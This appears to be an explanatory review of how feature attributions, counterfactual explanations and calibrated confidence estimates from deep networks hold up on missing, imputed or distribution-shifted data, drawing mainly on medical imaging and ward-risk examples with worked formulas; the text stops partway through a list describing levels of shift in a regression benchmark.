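# Reliability of explanations and uncertainty estimates for deep models on incomplete or shifted data

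## What are explanations, uncertainty estimates, incomplete data and shifted data?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, often millions. Training sets these parameters so that the network's outputs match known answers on a collection of examples. The network can then make predictions from new inputs, such as images or patient records. With so many parameters, a user cannot tell from them why a patient received a particular score or how far to trust it. Researchers have therefore developed explanations, which describe what a prediction depended on, and uncertainty estimates, which describe how likely the prediction is to be wrong or how far it may be from the truth. Users need both most when an input has gaps, contains noise or comes from a source unlike the training data, but both can also fail under these conditions.

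In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained deep convolutional networks, the usual type for images, to detect cancer in mammograms. They set the decision threshold on images from one scanner, at the score where sensitivity (the share of cancers that the model flags) equals specificity (the share of healthy cases that it clears). On images from another manufacturer's scanner, the model still ranked cancers above healthy images well, but its scores had shifted overall, so the old threshold no longer balanced sensitivity and specificity. Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, was 0.295. A correction that realigned the scores with those from the first scanner, and needed no diagnoses for the new images, raised it to 0.651. On two other unfamiliar scanners the correction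 hardly changed the index (0.599 to 0.594, and 0.644 to 0.640), although the balance between sensitivity and specificity had shifted there too.

A blood test may also be missing. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* compares deep models that estimate whether patients on a hospital ward will get worse. Their inputs include 55 structured variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, among them lactate, a blood value that doctors watch as a warning sign of shock. Where a lactate result was missing, the researchers gave the network an ordinary number in its place: the patient's last result if it was no more than 24 hours old, and otherwise the median of the patients in the development data.

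A doctor who sees a high risk score for such a patient would want the explanation to show whether the score depends on the lactate, and whether anyone measured it. The doctor would also want the confidence score to match outcomes, so that about eight in ten patients with a stated risk of 80% deteriorate. This should also hold for patients with a guessed lactate or a scan from the new machine.

### Feature attributions and counterfactuals

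The features of an input are its separate parts, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a message or the laboratory values in a record. A feature attribution gives each feature a score for its effect on one prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) illustrate this in *Why Should I Trust You?* with a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can compare this list with their own knowledge of flu.

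In a linear model the scores are easy to find. If the model adds 3 points of risk for each unit of lactate, and the patient's lactate is 4 where the average is 2, lactate has contributed 6 points compared with an average patient. A deep network has no single coefficient per feature, because the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. Many methods therefore borrow the Shapley value from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it through a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find the fair share of employee $i$, one compares the profit of every possible group with and without that employee and takes a weighted average of the differences:

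$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the set of all employees, $S$ is a group without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the profit of that group. The fraction is the chance that exactly the group $S$ is already at work when $i$ arrives, if all orders of arrival are equally likely.

For a prediction, features replace employees and the model's output replaces profit. For example, a model might predict a risk of 0.10 without any data about a patient, 0.25 with only the lactate, 0.15 with only the blood pressure, and 0.40 with both. Lactate adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.20. Blood pressure adds 0.05 or 0.15, which averages to 0.10. The two values sum to 0.30, the difference between 0.10 and 0.40.

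Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that for a given $v$ only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the scores add up to the prediction, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Their method, SHAP, is now the best-known attribution method of this family. The proof does not specify $v$, and choosing it is the hard part in practice because most networks need a value for every feature, so someone must decide what replaces an absent one. Chen and colleagues describe three common choices. The first is to insert a fixed baseline value. The second is to average the output over values drawn from the data at large, which gives marginal Shapley values. The third is to average over values that fit the features still present, which gives conditional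 Shapley values. Conditional values can assign credit to a feature that the model ignores if it correlates with one that the model uses. With a fixed baseline, attributions can depend on how a feature is coded. In a small linear example by Chen and colleagues with an all-zero baseline, the attribution to one man's gender is 0 under one coding of gender and −10 under the opposite coding, though both versions of the model give identical predictions.

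LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, switches off random sets of words or image patches in an input and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model with few terms to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients are the scores for the words or patches. They describe the network only near that input, and may do so badly if the network's response there is strongly non-linear.

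Gradient methods use the slope of the output: how much it changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. A single backward pass through the network yields the slopes for all features, but a slope can mislead where the function levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so a plain gradient assigns no effect to the only feature there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and multiplies by the distance:

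$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the average slope from 0 to 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the correct value.

Two explanation methods can each follow their own rules exactly and still disagree. One example is a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the first feature, because the smaller number sets the output. The Shapley value splits it equally, because neither feature raises the output without the other. The model does not determine which answer is right, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

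A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, as close as possible to the original, that receives a different prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell also trained a small neural network to score the risk of diabetes, then searched for the smallest change to a person's data that would give a score of about 0.5. For one woman, only her serum insulin level had to change, to 154.3.

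"As close as possible" depends on how one measures distance. For a model that scores law students on their grade average, entrance-exam result and race, unscaled squared distance led the search to values such as 0.3 and −0.3 for race, which the data record only as 0 or 1. When Wachter and colleagues forced race to be 0 or 1, the same distance produced grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. Scaling each change by the feature's usual spread brought the grades back into a sensible range. Without such restrictions and scaling, a counterfactual can describe a person who could not exist, and the network's output for that person is unreliable.

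### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because a sensible-looking highlight signals a correct answer, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

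Faithfulness and plausibility are both separate from whether the prediction is correct. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts a definition that distinguishes a faithful explanation from a sound argument for the right answer, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) likewise treats plausibility as independent of whether the model was correct. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An explanation that lists those words is implausible as an argument about religion, but it is useful because it shows that the accuracy will not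 carry over to messages from elsewhere.

*Explainability and uncertainty* (Salvi, Seoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a parallel case in medicine, in which a model was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because the training images of malignant lesions contained more rulers. A faithful attribution would mark the ruler, while one that marked the edge of the lesion would reassure a dermatologist and hide the model's reliance on the ruler.

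Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful to the model because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Researchers instead alter inputs or models and check whether the outputs change as the explanation implies. Since any explanation simpler than the model loses something, Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend assessing degrees of faithfulness on particular tasks and kinds of input, rather than labeling explanations faithful or unfaithful. That advice suits incomplete and shifted data because a method may be faithful enough on ordinary inputs and much less so on unusual ones.

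### Confidence, calibration and coverage

A classifier usually outputs a predictive probability for each possible answer, and its confidence is the probability of the answer it selects. A model that predicts a quantity, such as days in hospital, can instead give a prediction interval, such as "between 3 and 9 days, with 90% probability". Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that people may not question a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 95%, whereas high stated uncertainty gives them the chance to step in.

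Uncertainty is usually divided into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself. Two patients with identical records may fare differently, and more training data will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model. A network trained on only three patients with a rare disease has a lot of this uncertainty, and data from three thousand more would remove most of it. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split is a modelling convention, and that the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and its features. For example, differences in outcome that lactate would explain are aleatoric for a model that never receives lactate, but epistemic for a doctor, who can measure it with a blood test.

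Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures it by sorting predictions into groups $b$ with similar confidence and averaging the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the size $n_b$ of each group out of $N$ predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

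A model might make 100 predictions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. If 48 of the 60 are right, their accuracy is 0.8, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. If 24 of the 40 are right, their accuracy is 0.6, and the gap is zero. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If the 100 predictions concern a yes-or-no question, each right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81; with the answers at 0.6 included, the average is 0.198. A model that is also right 72 times but always states a confidence of 0.72 has a perfect ECE of zero. Its Brier score is slightly worse, at 0.202, because it gives easy and hard cases the same confidence. A low ECE therefore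 does not mean that the confidence is informative about any particular patient.

The ECE has two further weaknesses on shifted data. First, a model that is overconfident on one scanner and underconfident on another can look calibrated on the pooled images, because the errors cancel within each confidence group. Second, the ECE is less reliable on small groups, which limits what can be learned by splitting the data by scanner. *A multimodal deep learning model for predicting impending rupture* reports an ECE of 0.160 on 33 patients for a deep model of abdominal aortic aneurysms, with values from 0.125 to 0.219 for the separate brands of CT scanner. The paper describes calibration as acceptable in all subgroups. But each brand contributed only 3 to 16 patients, and chance alone produces gaps of this size in such small groups, so the figures can neither confirm nor rule out a difference between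 scanners.

Coverage measures the reliability of intervals and sets of possible answers. It is the share of cases in which the interval or set contains the true value. If 90% intervals for length of hospital stay contain the actual stay for 90 of 100 patients, coverage is on target. Coverage means little without the interval's width, because an interval from zero to 365 days would cover nearly every patient but be too wide to be useful. Conformal prediction, which builds intervals from a model's past errors, guarantees coverage under stated conditions on the data.

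### Shifted and noisy data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it encounters in use. It is common in medicine. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology. In that review, 81% of the algorithms lost accuracy on external data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

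The main types differ in which part of the relation between inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$ changes.

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change, while the chance of each outcome for a given input stays the same. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of a new screening procedure that makes some laboratory values rarer in the records.
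- **Label shift:** the outcomes become more or less frequent, while the inputs that go with each outcome look the same. A flu model built on winter patients meets it in summer. Changes in disease prevalence are among the causes of failure listed in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, along with new treatment protocols and new laboratory hardware.
- **Concept shift:** the same input now goes with a different chance of the outcome. A model of COVID-19 deaths built before vaccination would overestimate the risk once most patients had received the vaccine.

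The vaccine example comes from *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*, which classifies it as "data shift" and reserves "concept shift" for new or changing classes of disease. The distinction affects how the change can be detected and handled. If the record shows who has been vaccinated, the change is partly in the inputs, and a model trained on enough vaccinated patients could account for it. If the record does not show vaccination, the same record now corresponds to a lower risk, which can be detected only by examining outcomes.

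Measurement noise is random error in a recorded value, such as a blood pressure reading that is 5 points too high one minute and 5 too low the next. Averaging repeated measurements reduces this noise but does not correct a systematic change. When Roschewitz and colleagues simulated a software update that sharpened every image, the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted suddenly. An out-of-distribution input is a more extreme case, of a kind rare or absent in the training data, such as a chest X-ray sent to a mammography model by mistake.

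### Missing values and removed values

An input's mask records which of its features are missing. In *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) write it as a row of ones and zeros, where 1 marks a missing feature. If an input has three features, with the first missing and the others equal to 6 and 2, its mask is (1, 0, 0). With $d$ features there are $2^d$ possible masks, so when $d$ is large, most of them never occur in a real dataset.

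Why a value is missing matters as much as which one. Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What the chance of a gap depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random (MCAR) | Nothing in the data | A measuring device fails |
| Missing at random (MAR) | Only observed values | Doctors order lactate only when the recorded blood pressure is low |
| Missing not at random (MNAR) | Also unobserved values | The analyser returns no result when lactate is above its range |

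Observed data alone cannot show whether values are MAR or MNAR, because the distinction depends on the missing values themselves. Hospital records also do not distinguish tests that were never done from tests that were done but not recorded, as *Development of risk prediction models to predict urine culture growth for adults*, a study protocol, notes. The protocol treats unrecorded past illnesses as absent. Its baseline model, a logistic regression, uses estimates based on MAR for missing vital signs and laboratory values from the current visit. Both assumptions are reasonable, but a user of the finished model will not see them.

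Imputation means filling in missing values. Single imputation inserts one number, such as yesterday's lactate. It is quick, but the model then treats a guess as a measurement, and *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* lists understated uncertainty among the drawbacks of such simple methods. Multiple imputation inserts several plausible values and runs the model on each. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, which presents COVID-19 survival models, uses five random draws for each missing value and proposes reporting the resulting range of risks for a patient along with the average. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* concludes that multiple imputation may be too slow for real-time use, and that carrying the last value forward gives reasonable predictions where measurements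 are frequent. The second conclusion concerns accuracy, and a single carried-forward value still gives no range of risks.

Explanation methods that use feature removal also create gaps in inputs. They replace a known value with a placeholder or a substitute and measure how the prediction changes. SHAP replaces values because, as Lundberg and Lee note, most models cannot accept arbitrary patterns of missing inputs. Computing exact Shapley values for the ward model's 55 variables would require about 36 million billion combinations of present and absent features, so practical methods sample some of them or use shortcuts.

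An explanation method may remove a known lactate of 4 to test how much the value mattered to the model's output. When nobody measured the lactate, the task is to estimate what it might have been and how much less certain the prediction should be. The two gaps also have different causes. On a ward, a missing lactate may mean that the doctor saw no cause for concern, and a network can correctly learn to lower the risk when the field is blank. If an explanation method then blanks out a measured lactate, the network may lower the risk for the same reason, although no doctor made that judgement. The attribution will then assign to the lactate value an effect that the blank caused.

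Both kinds of gap can occur in the same record. Lundberg and Lee's condition that an absent feature scores zero doesn't apply to an imputed value, because the network receives a number and the explanation method counts the feature as present. Their formula for linear models multiplies a feature's coefficient by the difference between its value and the average. A missing lactate value filled in with the average therefore scores zero, but one filled in with yesterday's high result may score higher than anything else in the record, even though nobody has measured the patient's lactate today.

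## Does a network's stated confidence stay accurate when the data shift?

When the data shift, most networks become overconfident because their accuracy falls faster than their confidence. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Accuracy* by adding simulated cloud to satellite and aerial images. They tested 16 encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and trained a small linear classifier on the features from each. On clean images, the average accuracy was 0.84 and the expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.04. At the third of five levels of cloud, accuracy was 0.34, and the ECE of every encoder but one exceeded 0.2. Nearly all the models were overconfident.

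### Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's last layer produces one number for each class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 0 gives a confidence of 0.50, a gap of 2.2 gives 0.90, and a gap of 5 gives 0.99. A large gap means the input lies well to one side of the network's learned boundary between the classes. The formula contains no term for how closely the input resembles the training data.

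In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a common type of network can give confidence close to 1 on inputs far from its training data. These networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay positive, the network is a linear function of its input, so it divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies one linear function in each. If one multiplies an input by a larger and larger factor, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 1.

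Suppose that, in the outermost region, the gap between the network's scores for "will deteriorate" and "will stay stable" is 0.4 times the patient's lactate. A lactate of 4 mmol/L gives a gap of 1.6 and a confidence of 0.83. If a laboratory sends the same result in mg/dL by mistake, the number becomes 36, the gap becomes 14.4, and the confidence rises above 0.999999.

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled up without limit. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence on such bounded inputs cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. It can still be far too high. For images, Hein and colleagues proposed training the network to give low confidence on inputs from outside the training distribution and on the worst case near each such input. This reduced confidence far from the training data and left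 the test error on the original task about the same.

A cloudy satellite image is not far from the training data in that sense, so the network's high confidence needs another explanation. Lehmann and colleagues compared the features of clean and corrupted images, using an index that equals 1 when the arrangement of the features stays the same. It averaged 0.82 for the eight encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images and 0.61 for the seven pretrained on ordinary photographs. If the features hardly change, the classifier has little information to indicate that the image has changed. In the satellite group, 14% of test images had an unusually large change in features and were misclassified with confidence above 0.9, against 6% in the other group. These are correlations, and the encoders also differ in size and design. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had equally stable features but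 was the least overconfident of all, so stable features alone do not produce overconfidence.

### Changes that the inputs cannot reveal

A pure concept shift leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, so no method that uses only inputs can detect it. If 80% of patients with a particular record deteriorate and an unrecorded vaccination programme lowers that share to 50%, a fixed network still predicts the same risk for that record, so its prediction must be wrong either before or after the programme. Any uncertainty estimate computed from the records also stays the same, whether it uses disagreement between networks or distance from the training data.

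In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) trained models to convert readings from a cheap roadside air-quality sensor into carbon monoxide concentrations. They trained the models on data from before December 2004 and tested them on the following winter. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range, but cold weather and ageing sensors had changed the relation between the readings and the gas concentration. On held-out hours from the earlier period, 95% intervals from an ensemble of networks contained the true value at least 93% of the time, so validation on those months did not reveal the problem. From December to March, the monthly figure was between 77% and 84%.

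### What temperature scaling can correct

Temperature scaling is the most common fix for overconfidence. It divides all of a trained network's logits by a single number $T$, the temperature, before softmax. $T$ is chosen to make the true labels of a held-out calibration set most probable. A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits, which lowers confidence. Scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so it doesn't change accuracy.

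Suppose a two-class network produces a logit gap of 2.2 on a group of cases, which gives a confidence of 0.90, but it is right on only 80% of them. Dividing the gap by a temperature of 1.59 reduces it to 1.38 and the confidence to 0.80, which matches the accuracy on clean data. If a shift then cuts the accuracy on cases with this gap to 0.50, the confidence stays at 0.80. The error is now 0.30, which is still large, though smaller than the 0.40 without scaling. Lowering the confidence to 0.60 would require a temperature of 5.4, and no finite temperature would lower it to 0.50. A user could find the right temperature only with labels from the shifted data.

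*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods for classifiers under shift. According to Lehmann and colleagues, it showed that temperature scaling works on data like the training data but frequently fails under even moderate shift. They found the same in their own experiment seven years later, in which they fitted the temperature on 400 clean images per dataset. At the third level of cloud, the average ECE of the satellite encoders was 0.400 without scaling and 0.403 with it. For the encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs, it was 0.241 without scaling and 0.251 with it.

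### How other methods respond to unfamiliar inputs

Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every input, even one unlike the training data. Several other methods try to lower confidence, or widen uncertainty intervals, specifically for inputs where the network has seen little similar data.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, with the same design and the same training data. Each starts from different random parameters and receives the examples in a different order, so each arrives at a somewhat different function. For a new input, one runs all the networks and averages their probabilities. Where the training data leave little room for doubt, the members tend to agree. Elsewhere they may give probabilities such as 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, which average to 0.75. If the target is a quantity, each member $m$ of the $M$ networks outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance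 $\sigma_m^2$, and the combined variance is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sigma_m^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The average of the members' variances is the aleatoric part, and the spread of their means is the epistemic part. For example, if three networks predict hospital stays of 4, 5 and 6 days, each with a variance of 1, the total variance is 1.67 and the 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 7.5 days. If all three predict 5 days, the interval shrinks to between 3 and 7 days. The method multiplies the cost of training, storage and prediction by the number of networks. It also depends on the members disagreeing. Lawal and colleagues point out that networks of rectified linear units extend straight lines beyond their data, so they reveal an unfamiliar input only if their lines happen to diverge.

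Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. During training, dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Normally all units are active when the network makes predictions, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching some off and runs the same input many times. Lawal and colleagues used 100 runs and combined them with the formula above. This requires training and storing only one network, but each prediction takes many runs. Dropout also only varies a single solution, whereas in the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg, the methods with the strongest uncertainty estimates have members that reach separate solutions during training.

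Distance-aware output layers make confidence depend on how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) learns a centre for each class and computes the similarity $e^{-d^2/(2s^2)}$, where $d$ is the distance to the centre and $s$ sets the scale. With $s=1$, a distance of 0.5 gives a similarity of 0.88 and a distance of 3 gives 0.01. The last layer of the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance can grow away from the training examples. SNGP also limits how much the hidden layers can stretch distances. Both methods need only one run per prediction, and Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUQ and similar single-run methods among the best at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Both require changes to the network's design and training. They also cannot help if the encoder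 places a cloudy image among the clean ones, because the distance is then small.

Density-aware calibration applies the same idea after training. At several layers of the network, it measures how far an input's features are from their nearest neighbours in stored reference data, then adjusts the temperature for that input. With a logit gap of 2.2, an input near the reference data might receive a temperature of 1.59 and a confidence of 0.80, while a distant one might receive a temperature of 4 and a confidence of 0.63.

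| Method | Source of the uncertainty | What one trains or fits | Cost of each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Errors on labelled calibration data | One number, after training | One run |
| Deep ensemble | Disagreement between networks | Several networks | One run per network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Variation when units switch off | One network with dropout | Many runs, such as 100 |
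| Distance-aware output layer | Distance from training features | One network with a special last layer | One run |
| Density-aware calibration | Distance from stored examples | A rule for the temperature, after training | One run and a search for neighbours |

### Evidence from real shifts in image classification

Many tests of these methods use artificial noise or blur, and methods that work there may fail on natural changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore chose eight tasks with real shifts. Four were medical:

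- breast density on mammograms from different scanners;
- disease on chest X-rays from different scanners and populations;
- diabetic eye disease on photographs from different equipment and places;
- tissue slides with different stains.

Two more tasks used photographs of animals and objects whose subtypes differed between training and test. Of the last two, one tested classifiers on images from wildlife cameras in new locations, and the other shifted from photographs to other kinds of picture. The researchers combined five training losses with six network designs trained from scratch and four or five foundation models (networks pretrained on very large general collections), producing 420 classifiers across the eight tasks.

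The most effective fix for single networks, and one of the simplest, was to add pictures of textures, such as fabric or bark, to the calibration set and then fit the temperature as usual. The textures were unrelated to the tasks, and about one for every ten ordinary calibration images was enough. In all eight tasks, methods that used textures gave the best calibration on shifted data. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as energy-based calibration, a more complex method that sets a separate temperature for each image. Once the researchers accounted for the use of textures, they found no significant differences between the calibration methods.

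A likely reason is that a texture belongs to none of the classes, so high confidence in any class is unjustified. Fitting on such pictures therefore favours a higher temperature, which lowers confidence on all inputs. That would also explain why Roschewitz and colleagues found that ECE on unshifted data became worse on several tasks, sometimes substantially. In the two-class example above, raising the temperature from 1.59 to 3 would give a confidence of 0.68. The error on shifted data would fall from 0.30 to 0.18, but the error on clean data, where the confidence had been right, would rise to 0.12. Whether a hospital should use the higher temperature depends on how often it expects the shift and how harmful overconfidence would be compared with underconfidence.

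Density-aware calibration, which was designed for shifted data, improved calibration substantially on the mammograms, worsened it on the tissue slides with two of the calibration methods, and changed little on the chest X-rays or on the animal and object photographs. Detecting unusual inputs is therefore not enough, because their distance from the training data must also predict how much accuracy the network has lost. A new stain, for example, can make a slide look very different without making it correspondingly harder to classify.

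The choice of training loss mattered mainly for uncalibrated networks. Label smoothing replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one, and entropy regularisation rewards less concentrated predictions. Among uncalibrated networks, those trained with both had the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks, and using both cut ECE by about half in the two tasks with animals and objects. After calibration, no training loss consistently beat the standard one.

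Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, with every calibration method tested. The advantage was largest in the Brier score, which also reflects accuracy, but the foundation models also had lower expected calibration error. After a further test, the researchers attributed the gain to pretraining rather than the models' larger size. Temperature scaling with textures still improved the foundation models' calibration.

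### Are ensembles better calibrated than their members?

Studies disagree on whether ensembles are better calibrated than single models. Roschewitz and colleagues cite Rahaman and Thiery, who found deep ensembles no better calibrated than their members, and Wu and Gales, who argued on theoretical grounds that calibrated members need not form a calibrated ensemble. Kumar and colleagues and Seligmann and colleagues, however, found ensembles better calibrated or more robust. In Roschewitz and colleagues' own 2025 experiments, groups of three classifiers were better calibrated on shifted data than single classifiers, whatever the calibration method.

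An invented example shows how all these findings can be true. Three networks each answer a yes-or-no question with a confidence of 0.80. On clean data each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When all three agree, their average confidence in the answer is 0.80. When one disagrees, their average confidence in the majority's answer is (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.20)/3 = 0.60. The majority is right 90% of the time, but the average confidence across all questions is only 0.70, so three perfectly calibrated networks have formed an underconfident ensemble. If a shift reduces each network to guessing, with an accuracy of 0.50, the networks disagree more often and the average confidence falls to 0.65.

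| | Clean data: accuracy, confidence | Shifted data: accuracy, confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One calibrated network | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.80 |
| Average of three calibrated networks | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.65 |
| Same average, recalibrated on clean data | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.85 |

The ensemble is worse calibrated than its members on clean data but better calibrated on shifted data. Recalibrating the average removes its underconfidence on clean data, but that underconfidence is what helped under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues observed the same pattern in real networks. On shifted data, temperature scaling each member before averaging always gave a lower ECE than scaling the average. On unshifted data, scaling the average gave the lower ECE in five of the eight tasks. Studies of the same networks can therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they test on clean or shifted data.

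Texture images, though useful for single networks, often worsened the calibration of ensembles. On the retinal photographs, mammograms and tissue slides, they raised the error under shift and did more harm on unshifted data. Averaging already lowers confidence, so a second method that lowers it further can easily make the ensemble underconfident. The researchers recommend applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member, without textures, and then averaging. Their best overall results came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models.

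The choice of ensemble members also matters. The 2025 study drew its three members at random from a pool of different network designs, which gives them more opportunity to disagree than five copies of one design. Lehmann and colleagues built their ensembles from five linear classifiers on the same frozen encoder. All five used the same features, so if cloud left those features looking ordinary, every classifier received the same misleading input. These ensembles reduced calibration error only partly and unevenly. For the satellite encoder Prithvi, the ECE fell by 0.009 at the lightest level of cloud and by 0.026 at the third, but rose by 0.027 at the heaviest.

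### When the shift is severe

The same satellite study tested a Gaussian process in place of the linear classifier. Under heavy cloud, this roughly halved the ECE at comparable accuracy, but on clean images it tripled the ECE, from about 0.036 to 0.108. The usual form of the method, in which uncertainty depends on distance, gave unstable results for several encoders, so the researchers switched to a linear version. That version does not measure how far an input lies from the nearest training example, so the experiment only partly tests distance-aware layers.

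Encoders pretrained on satellite images were more overconfident under every type of corruption than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. This may not contradict the advantage of foundation models in the 2025 study, because Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretrained models with networks trained from scratch and adjusted the whole network to each task, while Lehmann and colleagues compared one kind of pretraining with another and left the encoders unchanged. Lehmann and colleagues also used synthetic corruptions that were more destructive at the higher levels, and average accuracy was only 0.15 under the heaviest cloud. Pretraining may thus help in general even if satellite images are not the best material for it.

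One use of confidence is to pick out doubtful cases for a person to review. Lehmann and colleagues set aside the 10% of images with the lowest confidence and measured how much accuracy improved on the rest. The gain shrank to zero as the corruption grew, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative. A reviewer who received only the low-confidence images would have missed the confident errors. The ECE does not measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

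In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) study this weakness for yes-or-no decisions in which a false alarm and a missed case carry fixed penalties. They prove that no weighting of the possible penalties makes the ECE rank models by the value of the resulting decisions. For example, a doctor who treats every patient with a predicted risk above 0.20 makes the same decision at 0.70 as at 0.90, although the ECE may differ greatly. A small error around 0.20 could matter much more because it could change the decision. The Brier score does rank models by the value of such decisions, but only if every ratio between the two penalties counts equally, which few hospitals would accept. An improvement in ECE under shift is therefore evidence that confidence is more accurate on average, but a user still has to check the decisions that depend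 on it.

### Intervals for quantities under graded shift

Regression raises the same problem in a different form, since a model that predicts a quantity can admit ignorance by widening its interval. Lawal and colleagues tested whether 12 methods do this on seven engineering datasets. The targets included the strength of concrete, the heating needs of buildings, the output of a power plant and the remaining life of jet engines. Each dataset had three levels of shift:

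- **No shift:** the test cases were a random sample from the same source as the training data.
- **Soft shift:** the test cases leaned towards one end of a physical variable, such as hotter days, but still overlapped with the training data.
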